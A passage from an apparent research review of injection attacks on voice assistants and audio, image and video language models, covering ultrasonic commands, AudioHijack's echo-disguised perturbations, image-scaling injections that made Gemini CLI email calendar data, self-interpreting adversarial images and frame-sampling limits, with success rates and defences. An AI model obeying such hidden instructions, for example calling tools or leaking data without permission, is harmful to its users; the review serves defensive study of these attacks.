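The most direct defense against ultrasonic commands is a microphone that doesn't respond to ultrasound. The DolphinAttack paper recommends this and also proposes a circuit, placed before the low-pass filter, that would detect ultrasound carrying a voice and subtract the resulting command. Genuine speech has no matching ultrasonic signal, so the circuit should not alter it. Both measures are hardware changes, so they don't help people who already own a vulnerable phone.

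The iPhone 6 Plus, an older phone, resisted inaudible commands but also responded poorly to quiet speech. DolphinAttack could wake it only from two centimetres away and couldn't get it to recognise a command, and NUIT failed on it entirely. Xia and colleagues traced this to the phone's low-gain amplifier, which strengthens the signal less. Its output stayed proportional to the input up to about 115 decibels, compared with 73 for the iPhone X. But when the researchers played a softly spoken command from 50 centimetres away, the 6 Plus woke 10% of the time and never recognised the command, while the iPhone X and XR succeeded every time. They suggest this poor response to quiet speech may be why Apple later moved to higher gain.

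Another defense, which works only on devices with several microphones, is to compare how loud a sound is at each one. Ultrasound fades faster than audible sound as it travels, so it leaves a different pattern of loudness across the microphones. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023), a survey, reports that a system called EarArray used this difference to detect inaudible commands with 99% accuracy.

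Software that looks for leftover ultrasound in the recording would be cheaper to install. Xia and colleagues proposed a defence that relies on a microphone's ability to pick up near-ultrasound, and it made no errors in simulation. But Ling and colleagues examined recordings from three devices and found that two of the devices, the iPhone 14 Pro and the commercial microphone, had filtered out the near-ultrasound and let the command through. A detector that works only on the stored recording can't recover what the hardware discarded, so device makers would have to run the check before the filtering.

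Online services could also remove near-ultrasound from videos before people play them. In Xia and colleagues' tests, saving the audio as an MP3, which discards much of the sound above 16 kHz, stopped the same-device attack on Siri. It didn't stop the attack on Google Assistant, Alexa or Cortana, apparently because their wake phrases need a narrower range of frequencies. AAC didn't stop even the attack on Siri. Compression meant to save space is therefore not a dependable defence, though a filter designed to remove near-ultrasound might work better.

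In the low-frequency study, suppressing the low frequencies worked less well than detecting the interference and asking the user to repeat the recording. With a clean second recording, the latter approach raised average accuracy under attack from 28.5% to 46.1%. But when the researchers forced a second recording of clean audio, Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 75% to 62%. The filter's weak result is surprising because speech needs almost nothing below 20 hertz and the interference lies almost entirely below the range of speech. This result needs checking with real microphones.

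A frequency filter can't remove a masked or noise-like command that shares frequencies with speech without damaging the speech. A better microphone doesn't help either, because it captures the altered sound more faithfully. These defences therefore don't stop attacks such as AudioHijack, which hide their changes inside an audible recording. An uploaded file also doesn't pass through the user's microphone.

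## Instructions hidden in recordings given to audio-language models

People also give assistants audio files, such as podcasts, voice messages and meetings they want summarised. An attacker who alters such a file doesn't have to transmit sound across a room, but the user may play the file and notice the change.

### The 2023 proof of concept

Chen and colleagues' comparison of earlier attacks included only one of this kind, from *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes white-box attacks on two open models, LLaVA (which takes pictures) and PandaGPT (which also takes sound). In its scenario, an innocent user receives an audio clip by email or WhatsApp and asks a chatbot about it. Because the user gives the clip to the chatbot, the attack can reach even a chatbot with no connection to the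 outside world.

Two simpler methods failed. Adding a spoken command to a recording had no effect on these models. The researchers also considered changing a sound so that its encoded form would match that of a written command, but the sound and text encoders come from different models and produce dissimilar numbers. PandaGPT's sound encoder also reduces an entire recording to a list of numbers the size of one text token, which leaves little room for a sentence.

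The successful attack used a perturbation that made the model give an answer the attacker had chosen. In one example, PandaGPT responded to a sound with a phishing message. In others, the model's first reply contained an instruction, and the model followed it for the rest of the conversation because a chatbot's earlier replies are part of its input. One altered sound carried an instruction to mention Italy. The models could still discuss what was in the altered pictures and sounds.

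Bagdasaryan and colleagues set no limit on the size of the changes and didn't try to hide them. The user could also read the instruction in the model's first reply. The researchers give sample conversations but no success rates, and they warn that repeating the conversations may produce different replies. Their paper therefore shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works or whether a user would miss it.

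### Instructions that anyone can hear

By 2025, some models understood speech well enough to follow a spoken instruction in a recording without any calculated changes. Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, tested five models this way. The user supplied a recording and a typed question, and the attacker added ordinary, audible sound to the recording. There were four kinds of attack:

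- An unrelated noise misled the model about the recording. For example, the sound of a toilet flushing could change its guess about where a conversation took place from an office to a bathroom.
- A second voice asked a different question, to see whether the model would answer that one.
- A voice made a sexist generalisation before or after the user's recording, to bias the model's judgement of the speaker.
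- A voice gave false guidance on scoring when the user had asked the model to rate the emotion or sound quality of a recording.

The table shows how well the models resisted these attacks when their standing instructions didn't warn about them. The percentages are the share of attacks that failed. For the other scores, the maximum is 1 and means the added sound made no difference. In the two rating tasks, a score near 0 means the attack raised a poor recording's rating to about that of a good one.

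| Model | Unrelated noise | Competing question | Biased statement | Emotion rating | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 26% | 3% | 0.99 | not given | 0.33 |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 32% | 92% | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Salmonn | 64% | 48% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 19% | 94% | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

No model did well on everything. The biased statements hardly affected GPT-4o-audio, but it almost always answered the competing question. The 3% figure is less alarming than it looks because both questions were harmless and concerned the same research abstract, and a voice assistant should usually answer a spoken question. The test shows that a voice in the recording can take priority over the user's typed request, but not that the model would obey a stranger's harmful spoken request.

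The ranking of the models is less certain than it appears in the table. Hou and colleagues name Phi-4-multimodal in the text as the most robust model on emotion ratings, but their table gives it the lowest score and Salmonn the highest. They also report that models that follow instructions more strictly tend to be easier to mislead, and that models with stronger safety training tend to resist better. Both patterns are plausible, but they are based on only five models.

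According to the abstract of the published version, injected sound was particularly effective at the beginning of a recording. The detailed results are more mixed, and for some attacks no position was consistently better. Slowing the injected speech often made it more effective, as did raising its volume in the sound-quality task. The researchers relied largely on synthetic speech and didn't test calculated perturbations.

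A user who played one of these recordings would hear the second voice. The attacks are therefore indirect prompt injections but not hidden instructions.

### How AudioHijack takes over an answer

Chen and colleagues designed AudioHijack, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, to achieve similar control without a voice the user could hear. The attacker can change only the recording and doesn't see or influence what the user types or says. The attack requires white-box access to the target model or a closely related one.

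As in the 2023 work, the altered recording leads the model to begin its reply with words the attacker chose. The model then builds on those words, so if it begins by agreeing to search the web, for example, it tends to continue as if the user had asked for a search.

The same recording has to work with requests the attacker can't predict. The model divides its attention between the recording and the user's request, using weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next token. Chen and colleagues examined these weights in Voxtral-Mini, a small open model from Mistral AI. The user's request received most of the weight when the recording was unaltered, but the full attack shifted most of it to the recording.

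This shift helps explain why the attack works across different requests. When the researchers designed a recording for one request, it succeeded 18% to 65% of the time with other requests. Recordings designed for varied requests succeeded more than 77% of the time.

### Results on 13 open models

The main experiments covered 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including Qwen2-Audio, Google's Gemma-3n and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The models represented all three ways of joining audio to text, and some were small enough to run on phones.

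The researchers tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour. The model might:

- claim that it couldn't hear the recording
- refuse an ordinary request
- tell the user something false
- give the user a phishing link
- take on a different persona
- use a tool without the user's permission.

For everything except tool use, the researchers chose ten target replies and tested each on every model with 100 requests that they hadn't used to prepare the attack, for a total of 13,000 trials. The recordings lasted 15 seconds and contained speech, music or other sounds. The requests were typed or spoken. Three other language models judged whether each reply showed the intended misbehaviour, and the researchers averaged their verdicts.

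The average success rate across the models was between 84% and 94%, depending on the misbehaviour. Including the tool tests widens the range to 79%–96%, as reported in the paper's abstract. The length of the user's request made little difference, although success fell slightly when requests exceeded 100 tokens.

SpeechGPT resisted much better than the other models, with attack success rates between 15% and 42%. It represents sound using a list of only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas the other two discrete-token models have more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the shorter list gives an attacker fewer ways to make small adjustments that change what the model receives, but they didn't test this by varying the list size within one model. If they are right, a shorter list makes a model harder to attack but preserves less of the detail that makes audio-language models useful.

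Getting the attacker's chosen words into the reply didn't guarantee the intended result. The models VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni sometimes repeated the attacker's false statement and then corrected it. The researchers therefore reported both how often the exact words appeared and how often the model misbehaved. This section uses the second figure unless otherwise noted, because it is the better measure of harm.

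The attack also needs a long enough recording. On Voxtral-Mini, success was as low as 63% for some misbehaviours with 7.5-second recordings, but at least 75% for all of them at 10 seconds. Success also fell when the model's word choice was made more random. Tool misuse declined fastest, because a tool call has to follow an exact format.

### Making a model use tools

Three of the models could call tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool, wrote the call in the correct format and supplied the right details. In the hardest task, the model had to read the user's calendar and then email the entries to the attacker. Where the table gives a range, the researchers tried two ways of expressing the attacker's command.

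| Unauthorised action | Ultravox-v5 | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the web | 99–100% | 91–92% | 91–96% |
| Download a file | 86–100% | 78–83% | 89–95% |
| Read the calendar, then email it | 95% | 83% | 59% |

Voxtral-Mini's figure was 59% because it often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, even though the attacker's chosen words appeared in 89% of its replies. A user who saw that question could stop the attack.

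These tool calls are more serious than the other misbehaviours, such as false statements and phishing links, because they can do harm without fooling the user. An assistant with access to email, for example, can send private information before the user has read its reply.

### Longer recordings

To test whether the effect would fade in recordings longer than 15 seconds, Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of company earnings calls lasting up to ten minutes.

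| Length of recording | Share of it altered | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 25% | 97% |
| 3 minutes | 8.3% | 85% |
| 5 minutes | 5% | 76% |
| 7 minutes | 3.6% | 73% |
| 9 minutes | 2.8% | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 58% |
| 10 minutes, with 30 seconds altered | 5% | 89% |

The decline fits the explanation about attention, since a longer recording contains more tokens that can draw attention away from the altered ones. But success doesn't depend only on the share of the recording that is altered. Altering 15 seconds of a five-minute recording succeeded 76% of the time, while altering 30 seconds of a ten-minute one succeeded 89% of the time, though the share was 5% in both cases. An attacker may therefore be able to offset a recording's extra length while altering a smaller proportion of it.

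This evidence is narrow because the researchers tested only Gemma-3n, the smallest of the 13 models, and tried only to make it claim that it couldn't hear the recording. That is one of the easier results to obtain, so long recordings might succeed less often at making a model give a phishing link or call a tool. The researchers stopped at ten minutes because their two graphics cards were running out of memory. Preparation time was a lesser obstacle, rising from 32 minutes for a one-minute recording to 107 for a ten-minute one.

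### Tests on commercial agents

The researchers made recordings using their own copies of open models, then tested them on three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft Azure and two from Mistral. For each kind of misbehaviour, they chose 50 attacks that had already worked on the local copies.

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral-Mini | Mistral Voxtral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
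| Claims it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States something false | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Gives a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Changes persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

Selecting attacks that had already worked makes these rates higher than they would be for untested recordings. But a real attacker could do the same by testing recordings privately and sending out only those that succeed. The rates are therefore reasonable estimates for a careful attacker, but they aren't directly comparable with the results on the 13 open models.

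The first two agents are commercial versions of models whose parameters are public, so the attacker could develop the attack on an almost identical copy. Voxtral-Small is a harder test because it uses the same audio encoders as Voxtral-Mini but a different and much larger language model, with 24 billion parameters. The attack's success rate on Voxtral-Small averaged about 45% across the six misbehaviours, compared with about 72% on the commercial Voxtral-Mini. The rate was lowest for phishing links, probably because one wrong character makes a link useless to the attacker.

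Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't yet transfer well enough between models, especially models from different families. Even Voxtral-Small shared its encoders with the model used to prepare the attack. Hou and colleagues cite similar evidence from SpeechGuard, an earlier jailbreaking study in which attacks on audio models succeeded 90% of the time with white-box access and 10% without it.

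AudioHijack's targets didn't include closed models such as OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. The study used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash only to judge other models' replies. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker could hijack a leading closed model with a recording prepared on an unrelated open model.

Readers may also take the word "agent" to mean more than the researchers tested. The researchers sent recordings directly to the companies' models and defined the tools themselves, whereas a finished assistant might filter audio, restrict its tools or require the user's approval. Microsoft made this point in a statement to IEEE Spectrum, which Christian quotes in *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos*. The company said the study used "controlled, direct interactions with the model itself" and that it offers developers tools for adding further protection.

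That description of the study's limits is fair, but it leaves protection to application developers. Chen and colleagues had reported the weakness to Microsoft and Mistral. Microsoft didn't dispute the results or mention a change to the model, and Mistral didn't respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment.

### Whether the changes are inaudible

The paper describes AudioHijack's changes as "imperceptible", and much of the press coverage went further. Christian called them "completely undetectable to the human ear". CyberInsider's headline, *AI assistants can be hijacked and manipulated by inaudible sounds*, made a similar claim, as did *Researchers Demonstrate Inaudible Audio Attacks That Hijack AI Voice Assistants* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD in an incident database. The study doesn't support this wording because it involved no human subjects, so nobody tested whether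 listeners could hear the changes.

The evidence consists of calculations on the audio signals. The main one is the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the power of a recording with the power of the change to it:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of recording / power of change)

In AudioHijack, the ratio of the recording's power to the power of the change made to it was 28.6 decibels for everyday sounds, 29.3 for speech and 30.1 for music. At 30 decibels, the change has a thousandth of the recording's power.

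Hearing covers an enormous range of power, so a sound with a thousandth of the power of speech can still be audible. If the speech is at 60 decibels, that sound is at 30, about as loud as a whisper. Whether a listener notices it depends on its pitch, its timing and what else is playing, which the power ratio doesn't measure.

The researchers also used PESQ, a standard measure that predicts how listeners would rate the quality of speech compared with a reference recording. The maximum score is about 4.5. AudioHijack scored 3.16, while two conventional ways of adding a perturbation scored 2.23 and 1.18. By this measure AudioHijack degrades the audio much less than they do, but its score still implies some loss of quality.

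AudioHijack disguises its changes as reverberation, the echo that a room adds to sound. For these measurements, the researchers compared the attack with a version of the recording that already had ordinary reverberation, rather than with the original. This makes the figures harder to interpret, because neither includes the difference between the original and the echoing version. For a podcast recorded in a quiet studio, that difference might be the most noticeable one.

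This choice is defensible because a user normally hears only the altered file, so the attack needs to sound like a natural recording, not like one particular original. But a signal measure can't show whether it sounds natural, which has to be tested with listeners. The choice also complicates the comparison with conventional perturbations, which weren't given the same allowance for echo.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *AdvReverb* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023), explains why they chose echo. They argue that a defender can remove a truly inaudible perturbation, without affecting the speech, by filtering out everything people can't hear. A perturbation has to be audible to survive such a filter, so they designed the method behind AudioHijack to make changes that sound natural and go unnoticed.

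The same paper, which tested attacks on older systems that detect keywords, transcribe speech or identify speakers, says that signal measures can't fully reflect what listeners perceive, and it includes a listening test. The equal error rate was 0.33. At the point where the two kinds of error were equally common, listeners accepted about a third of the altered recordings as genuine and rejected about a third of the genuine ones. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect detection 0.

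Listeners in that test often missed the alteration, but they did better than chance. The AdvReverb recordings had signal-to-noise ratios between 18.7 and 30.3 decibels and PESQ scores between 3.11 and 3.82, and AudioHijack's figures fall within both ranges. People could therefore plausibly detect some AudioHijack recordings too, particularly if they were listening for something odd. However, the attacks differ, so this result can't replace a test of AudioHijack itself.

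Work by Qin and colleagues also shows why a listening test is necessary. When they asked people whether a recording contained noise, 83% said yes for masked recordings meant to survive playback in a room, compared with 6% for clean ones.

The press scenarios also differ from the experiments in how the sound reaches the model. Christian imagines a video playing in the background and hijacking a nearby smart speaker with access to photos and bank accounts. The researchers fed their recordings to the models as files, and they say they didn't examine devices or integrated platforms. The article does report that the attackers needed the full parameters of the target model, which is another important limit.

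### Attacks through the air

Adversarial noise can still work on an audio-language model after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, at least when the model is open and the attacker can study it. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), researchers played four seconds of such noise from a laptop, recorded it and gave the recording to Qwen2-Audio. In one comparison, the attack succeeded 70% of the time, and a further refinement raised that rate. The attack wasn't AudioHijack, so the result doesn't show that changes disguised as echo would survive as well.

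In the more recent *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who plays a command while the user is talking to an assistant. They describe AudioHijack as a white-box attack with a relatively narrow strategy, whereas their own attacker knows nothing about the model's parameters. This attacker uses ten ways of making speech hard for people to hear or understand, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, whispering, fast speech and foreign languages.

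They tested 11 models in a simulated environment with harmless stand-ins for tools such as payments and system settings. The table gives results for five of the models, averaged over the ten methods.

| Model | User's request completed without an attack | Attacker's command followed | User's request completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 59.7% | 36.8% |
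| GPT-4o-audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% |

More capable models tended to be easier to hijack, apparently because they were better at making out the attacker's command. Flash-Lite's low figure is therefore not a sign of good security, since it completed fewer than half of the users' own requests even without an attack. Qwen3-Omni-Flash was an exception to the trend, completing about as many ordinary requests as Gemini 3 Pro but following far fewer of the attacker's commands.

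The averages also combine methods with very different results. Across all 11 models, ultrasonic commands succeeded 82% of the time, foreign-language commands 72% and whispered ones 6%. A foreign-language command isn't hidden if the user can hear the voice, so Gemini 3 Pro's 69.1% success rate covers more than hidden instructions. The researchers generated the benchmark recordings digitally, so the ultrasound figure also depends on how well they simulated a real microphone.

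Liu and colleagues also ran physical tests, in which commands in a foreign language lost less of their effectiveness with distance than the inaudible methods did. In a study with volunteers, they tried selected attacks on a consumer device, the Doubao AI Smartphone. They report that the attacks worked and that participants found some of the commands hard to notice or understand.

These experiments include closed models from Google and OpenAI, a finished phone and human listeners, which fills some of the gaps in the AudioHijack study. But they play a separate sound over the user's speech, and none of the ten methods alters a recording the way AudioHijack does. The phone test therefore provides little evidence about whether a doctored podcast or meeting file would hijack the same device.

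## Instructions hidden in images and video frames

An instruction in a picture can be text that people overlook, text that appears only after software shrinks the picture, or a perturbation that contains no words. Researchers have demonstrated all three on still images. A video model receives only some of a video's frames, usually at reduced size, so an attack that works on a photograph may fail when the same photograph appears in a video.

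### Text that people overlook

People want assistants to read receipts, road signs and slides, so developers train models to read text in pictures. *Image-based Prompt Injection* explains that the model then treats any text it finds in a picture, including a command, as meaningful input.

In *MMA-SafetyBench*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) added official-looking stamps and notices to 200 pictures of receipts and résumés, then asked nine models to process them. An attack succeeded if the model's output followed the added text, for example by giving a false label or a malicious link. Success rates averaged 49% and ranged from 21% for Gemini 3 Pro to 79% for SEED-1.8. The rate was 51.5% for GPT-5 and 58% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

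The set-up favoured the attacker because the models had standing instructions to comply with administrative notices in documents. When the researchers switched to neutral instructions to treat a document's content as evidence and not as orders, the average fell only to 45%.

These results show that models often obey text in documents. However, the stamps were visible, and the researchers didn't test whether anyone would notice them. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier work, arguing that text placed in pictures is usually easy to notice.

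A person may be more likely to miss text in a busy street. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines wearable cameras that let people ask an assistant about their surroundings. In its digital tests, with 12 models and 600 images, some models were much more vulnerable than others, and stronger reasoning didn't necessarily make a model safer. The attacks worked best when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, for instance about navigation or safety.

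### A picture that changes when software shrinks it

Many systems shrink large pictures before the model receives them, which can completely change fine patterns. For example, if a row of pixels alternates between black and white and the software keeps every second one, the result is solid black or solid white. An attacker who knows how a system shrinks pictures can make one that looks harmless at full size but contains legible text at the smaller size.

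*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, documents this attack on working products. In the main demonstration, a user gave an ordinary-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for Gemini. The smaller copy contained instructions, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. It could do this without asking the user because the test used the default configuration for Zapier, a service that links applications, and that configuration approved every tool call automatically.

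The attack also worked on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Google's Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and the AI service Genspark. Before attacking each system, Trail of Bits had to work out how it shrank pictures. The company published demonstrations but no success rates, so the attack's reliability is unclear. The tests date from August 2025 and don't establish whether the same products are still vulnerable.

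Unlike the steganographic attacks discussed earlier, this one has an obvious decoder, the system's own resizing software, so a person can find the message by looking at the smaller copy. Trail of Bits recommends that developers avoid shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. The company says any system that does transform pictures should always show users a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture, so even a careful user could not spot the text.

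A preview is a good defence when a person uploads one picture and looks at it. It doesn't protect an agent that fetches pictures while its owner is away, and it wouldn't reveal a perturbation that contains no words. It is also impractical for long videos, since one hour sampled once a second produces 3,600 frames.

### Self-interpreting images

The self-interpreting images mentioned earlier contain no text at any size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, created them by adding perturbations that carry what they call meta-instructions. A meta-instruction makes the model answer the user's question about the picture in a way that also serves the attacker, for example with a positive tone, a political slant or a link, without dictating a fixed reply.

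For a model f, a question p, an original picture x and a perturbation δ, the answer is y = f(p, x + δ). The attack succeeds if:

α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1

Here α is 1 if the answer has the property z the attacker chose, and β is 1 if the answer is a proper response to the question about the original picture. The altered picture must also look similar to the original. The condition on β matters because a user would notice an answer unrelated to the question.

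In one example, a user showed LLaVA a chart of a falling share price and asked how the drop might affect investor confidence. LLaVA answered that the drop could hurt confidence when given the original chart, but described it as an opportunity to buy at a lower price when given a chart altered to produce a positive tone.

#### How far the answers shifted

The researchers tested MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, three open models built on language models with 13 billion parameters. They used 15 photographs, had ChatGPT write 100 questions about each, and kept 60% of these for testing. The table shows the share of answers with the chosen property, first for the original photographs and then for the altered ones.

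| Property the attacker chose | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive tone | 18% → 44% | 13% → 41% | 11% → 43% |
| Negative tone | 16% → 33% | 3% → 5% | 26% → 18% |
| Neutral tone | 66% → 70% | 84% → 85% | 63% → 83% |
| Informal style | 1% → 18% | 2% → 36% | 7% → 21% |
| Written in Spanish | 0% → 80% | 0% → 21% | 0% → 37% |
| Written in French | 0% → 79% | 0% → 31% | 0% → 36% |
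| Republican slant | 0% → 45% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 27% |
| Democratic slant | 0% → 38% | 0% → 15% | 0% → 37% |
| Promotes an investment scheme | 0% → 51% | 0% → 33% | 0% → 49% |
| Includes the attacker's link | 0% → 22% | 0% → 25% | 0% → 31% |

The perturbations clearly had an effect, but most failed more often than they succeeded. The negative tone hardly worked on LLaVA and backfired on InstructBLIP. The researchers also tested two other properties, English and a formal style, but at least 94% of answers already had these without an attack.

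Zhang and colleagues compared the altered pictures with typed requests for the same properties. Typed requests for a positive tone worked better on MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. But LLaVA answered in Spanish only 1% of the time when given a typed request, compared with 21% when given an altered picture. The researchers suspect that training these models to describe pictures suppressed some abilities of the underlying language model, and that the alterations restored them. Faint written commands had no effect on the three models, which couldn't read even black text on a white background.

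ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to both the question and the image. However, the perturbation changed the encoder's output a great deal. On a scale where identical outputs score 1, the MiniGPT-4 encoder's outputs for the original and altered pictures had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.69 for ordinary edits such as blurring or flipping and 0.54 for two unrelated pictures.

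When the researchers halved the largest permitted change to a pixel, the share of positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for unaltered pictures. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a strong effect and a change that is hard to see, though the study didn't test whether people would notice the changes.

#### Transfer to other models

The researchers also prepared pictures on one version of MiniGPT-4 and showed them to other models. On four open models, the share of positive answers rose by 17 to 34 percentage points. Pictures meant to produce a negative tone raised the share of negative answers by 9 to 31 points.

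GPT-4o, the only closed model tested, was much less affected. Pictures meant to produce positive answers lowered the positive share from 28% to 23%, and those meant to produce negative answers raised the negative share from 5% to 6%. Only the neutral pictures had a noticeable effect in the intended direction, raising the neutral share from 67% to 83%.

The transfer results that Zhang and colleagues call robust are robust only on the open models. Even the open-model figures are optimistic, because the researchers tried ten versions of each perturbation and kept the most successful. An attacker who couldn't test images on the victim's model wouldn't know which version to use.

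#### Defences

The researchers tested three defences that process a picture before MiniGPT-4 receives it: JPEG compression, random noise, and DiffPure, which cleans the picture with an image generator. They then tried to get past these defences by confining their changes to a visible patch of the picture. For comparison, 18% of answers about unaltered pictures were positive and 16% were negative.

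| Processing | Perturbation, positive | Perturbation, negative | Visible patch, positive | Visible patch, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 33% | 54% | 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% | 10% | 52% | 26% |
| Random noise | 66% | 32% | 55% | 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% | 11% | 25% | 18% |

JPEG compression removed most of the perturbation's effect but did little against the patch, while DiffPure largely stopped both. Random noise made positive answers more common, according to the paper's table, although the text says that all three methods blocked the original attack.

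Another defence compares the encoder's output for a picture with its output for slightly edited copies, which should be similar if the picture is normal. On MiniGPT-4, the average similarity was 0.86 for normal pictures and 0.61 for pictures altered for an attack. On LLaVA, the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, and the ranges overlapped, so the check couldn't reliably separate the two groups.

Zhang and colleagues left attacks on agents to future work. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tests some of these attacks, using perturbed pictures on web pages that agents view as screenshots. Across five open models, the average success rate was 97% when the picture filled 10% of the screenshot, 85% at 5% and 63% at 2%. Success could also fall as the perturbed area of a video frame shrinks, although the study used only still screenshots.

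### What survives the video pipeline

Frame sampling can remove an instruction entirely. Suppose the system takes one frame every g seconds, and the instruction appears at a random moment and stays on screen for d seconds. The chance that at least one sampled frame shows it is:

min(1, d/g)

Gemini samples one frame a second by default, so a two-second message always appears in a sampled frame. If a system takes only 64 frames from a ten-minute video, the chance of sampling the message is about 21%, and for an hour-long video it is under 4%. *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a four-second clip fits between frames taken eight seconds apart.

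Frame sampling makes it harder for an attacker to hide text in a video, because viewers see every frame and may notice a brief message that the model never receives. Keeping the message on screen longer makes it more likely to reach the model, but also gives viewers more time to read it. Faint text shown throughout the video would appear in every sampled frame, but it would have to stay legible after the system reduces each frame to tokens. Gemini's default setting uses only 66 tokens per frame, so large text is more likely to stay legible than small text.

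Video compression probably weakens perturbations, though this is an inference from still images. Video files normally use lossy compression, which discards fine detail, and a platform may compress an upload again. JPEG compression, which works in a broadly similar way, removed most of the effect of self-interpreting images on MiniGPT-4. The image-shrinking attack might also work on video, since video systems resize frames, but Trail of Bits demonstrated it only on still images, without video compression.

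Many video models then pool information by combining the features of neighbouring areas or frames. If a model averages eight frames and an attacker has altered one of them, that frame contributes only an eighth of the result.

*VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that attacks designed for still images can fail on video. The researchers tried to slow video models down by making them produce very long answers. On one set of driving videos, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B normally produced 28 tokens per answer. A still-image attack adapted to the sampled frames raised this only to 31, the same as random noise. The researchers' own attack, which concentrates its changes in a small patch, raised it to 334 and increased the response time from 1.1 to 9.4 seconds.

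This supports the argument that video processing weakens changes spread thinly across a frame, while a concentrated patch can survive. But Tang and colleagues had full access to the model, and their attack caused only delay. Making the model carry out an instruction may be harder because the attacker needs a particular response, not just a long one.

### Tests of instructions in video

Much of the research on attacking video models concerns jailbreaks by the user, or attacks that cause errors or delay. A few recent studies test instructions that a third party placed in a video, and all of them use readable text.

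The video part of *MMA-SafetyBench* used 191 test cases based on 13 videos, some as long as an hour. It placed a fake administrative notice in the last frame the agent retrieved, to test whether the agent would follow the notice instead of answering the user's question. The attack success rate averaged 69%, ranging from 41% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision to 88% for GLM-4.6V. The rate was 70% for GPT-5 and 55% for Gemini 3 Pro.

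As with the documents, the main instructions favoured the attacker, because they told the agent to prioritise system errors and administrative requirements. Under neutral instructions, the average was still 64%. The more serious limitation is that the researchers put the notice directly into a frame the agent had already retrieved, so the test shows how models respond once they have received the text, but not how often text in a video file would reach them.

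Cui, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FCMBench-Video*, used a more realistic method. In their benchmark videos, people show documents to a camera, as they might when applying for a loan. The researchers filmed a two-second clip of a written instruction to approve the application and added it to the end of each video. Nine models then processed the whole file with their usual settings. The open models sampled between one frame every two seconds and two frames a second.

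This design tests sampling and obedience together, and the attacker is plausibly an applicant trying to mislead the lender's assistant. However, the researchers call it a stress test and warn that it doesn't distinguish obedience from a tendency to favour whatever the model saw last. The instruction was also visible to anyone who watched to the end.

*Erase the Injected Region* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests the same models against attacks in images, video and audio, using the benchmark from *ARGUS* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). In each attack, the injected command is to print a random string. The command is a block of text beside the original image, a spoken passage in a recording, or a short clip of text in a video. The table gives results for the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni without any defence.

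| Medium | Command at least partly followed, 3B | Command at least partly followed, 7B | User's question answered correctly, 3B | User's question answered correctly, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 5% | 9% | 52% → 43% | 59% → 47% |
| Audio | 18% | 12% | 61% → 26% | 67% → 32% |
| Video | 29% | 19% | 38% → 20% | 38% → 27% |

Video attacks had the highest success rate on both models, but this doesn't show that video is inherently the easiest medium to attack, because the text in the videos appeared alone on the screen, while the text in the pictures appeared next to the original image. Audio attacks did the most damage to the user's own task. The 3B model followed the spoken command in only 18% of cases, but its accuracy on the questions fell by 35 percentage points, so counting obeyed commands can miss much of the harm.

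These rates are also much lower than those in *MMA-SafetyBench*, which used different models, more elaborate notices and a different measure of success. Neither set of figures predicts how often an attack would succeed against an ordinary assistant.

### Sound and picture together

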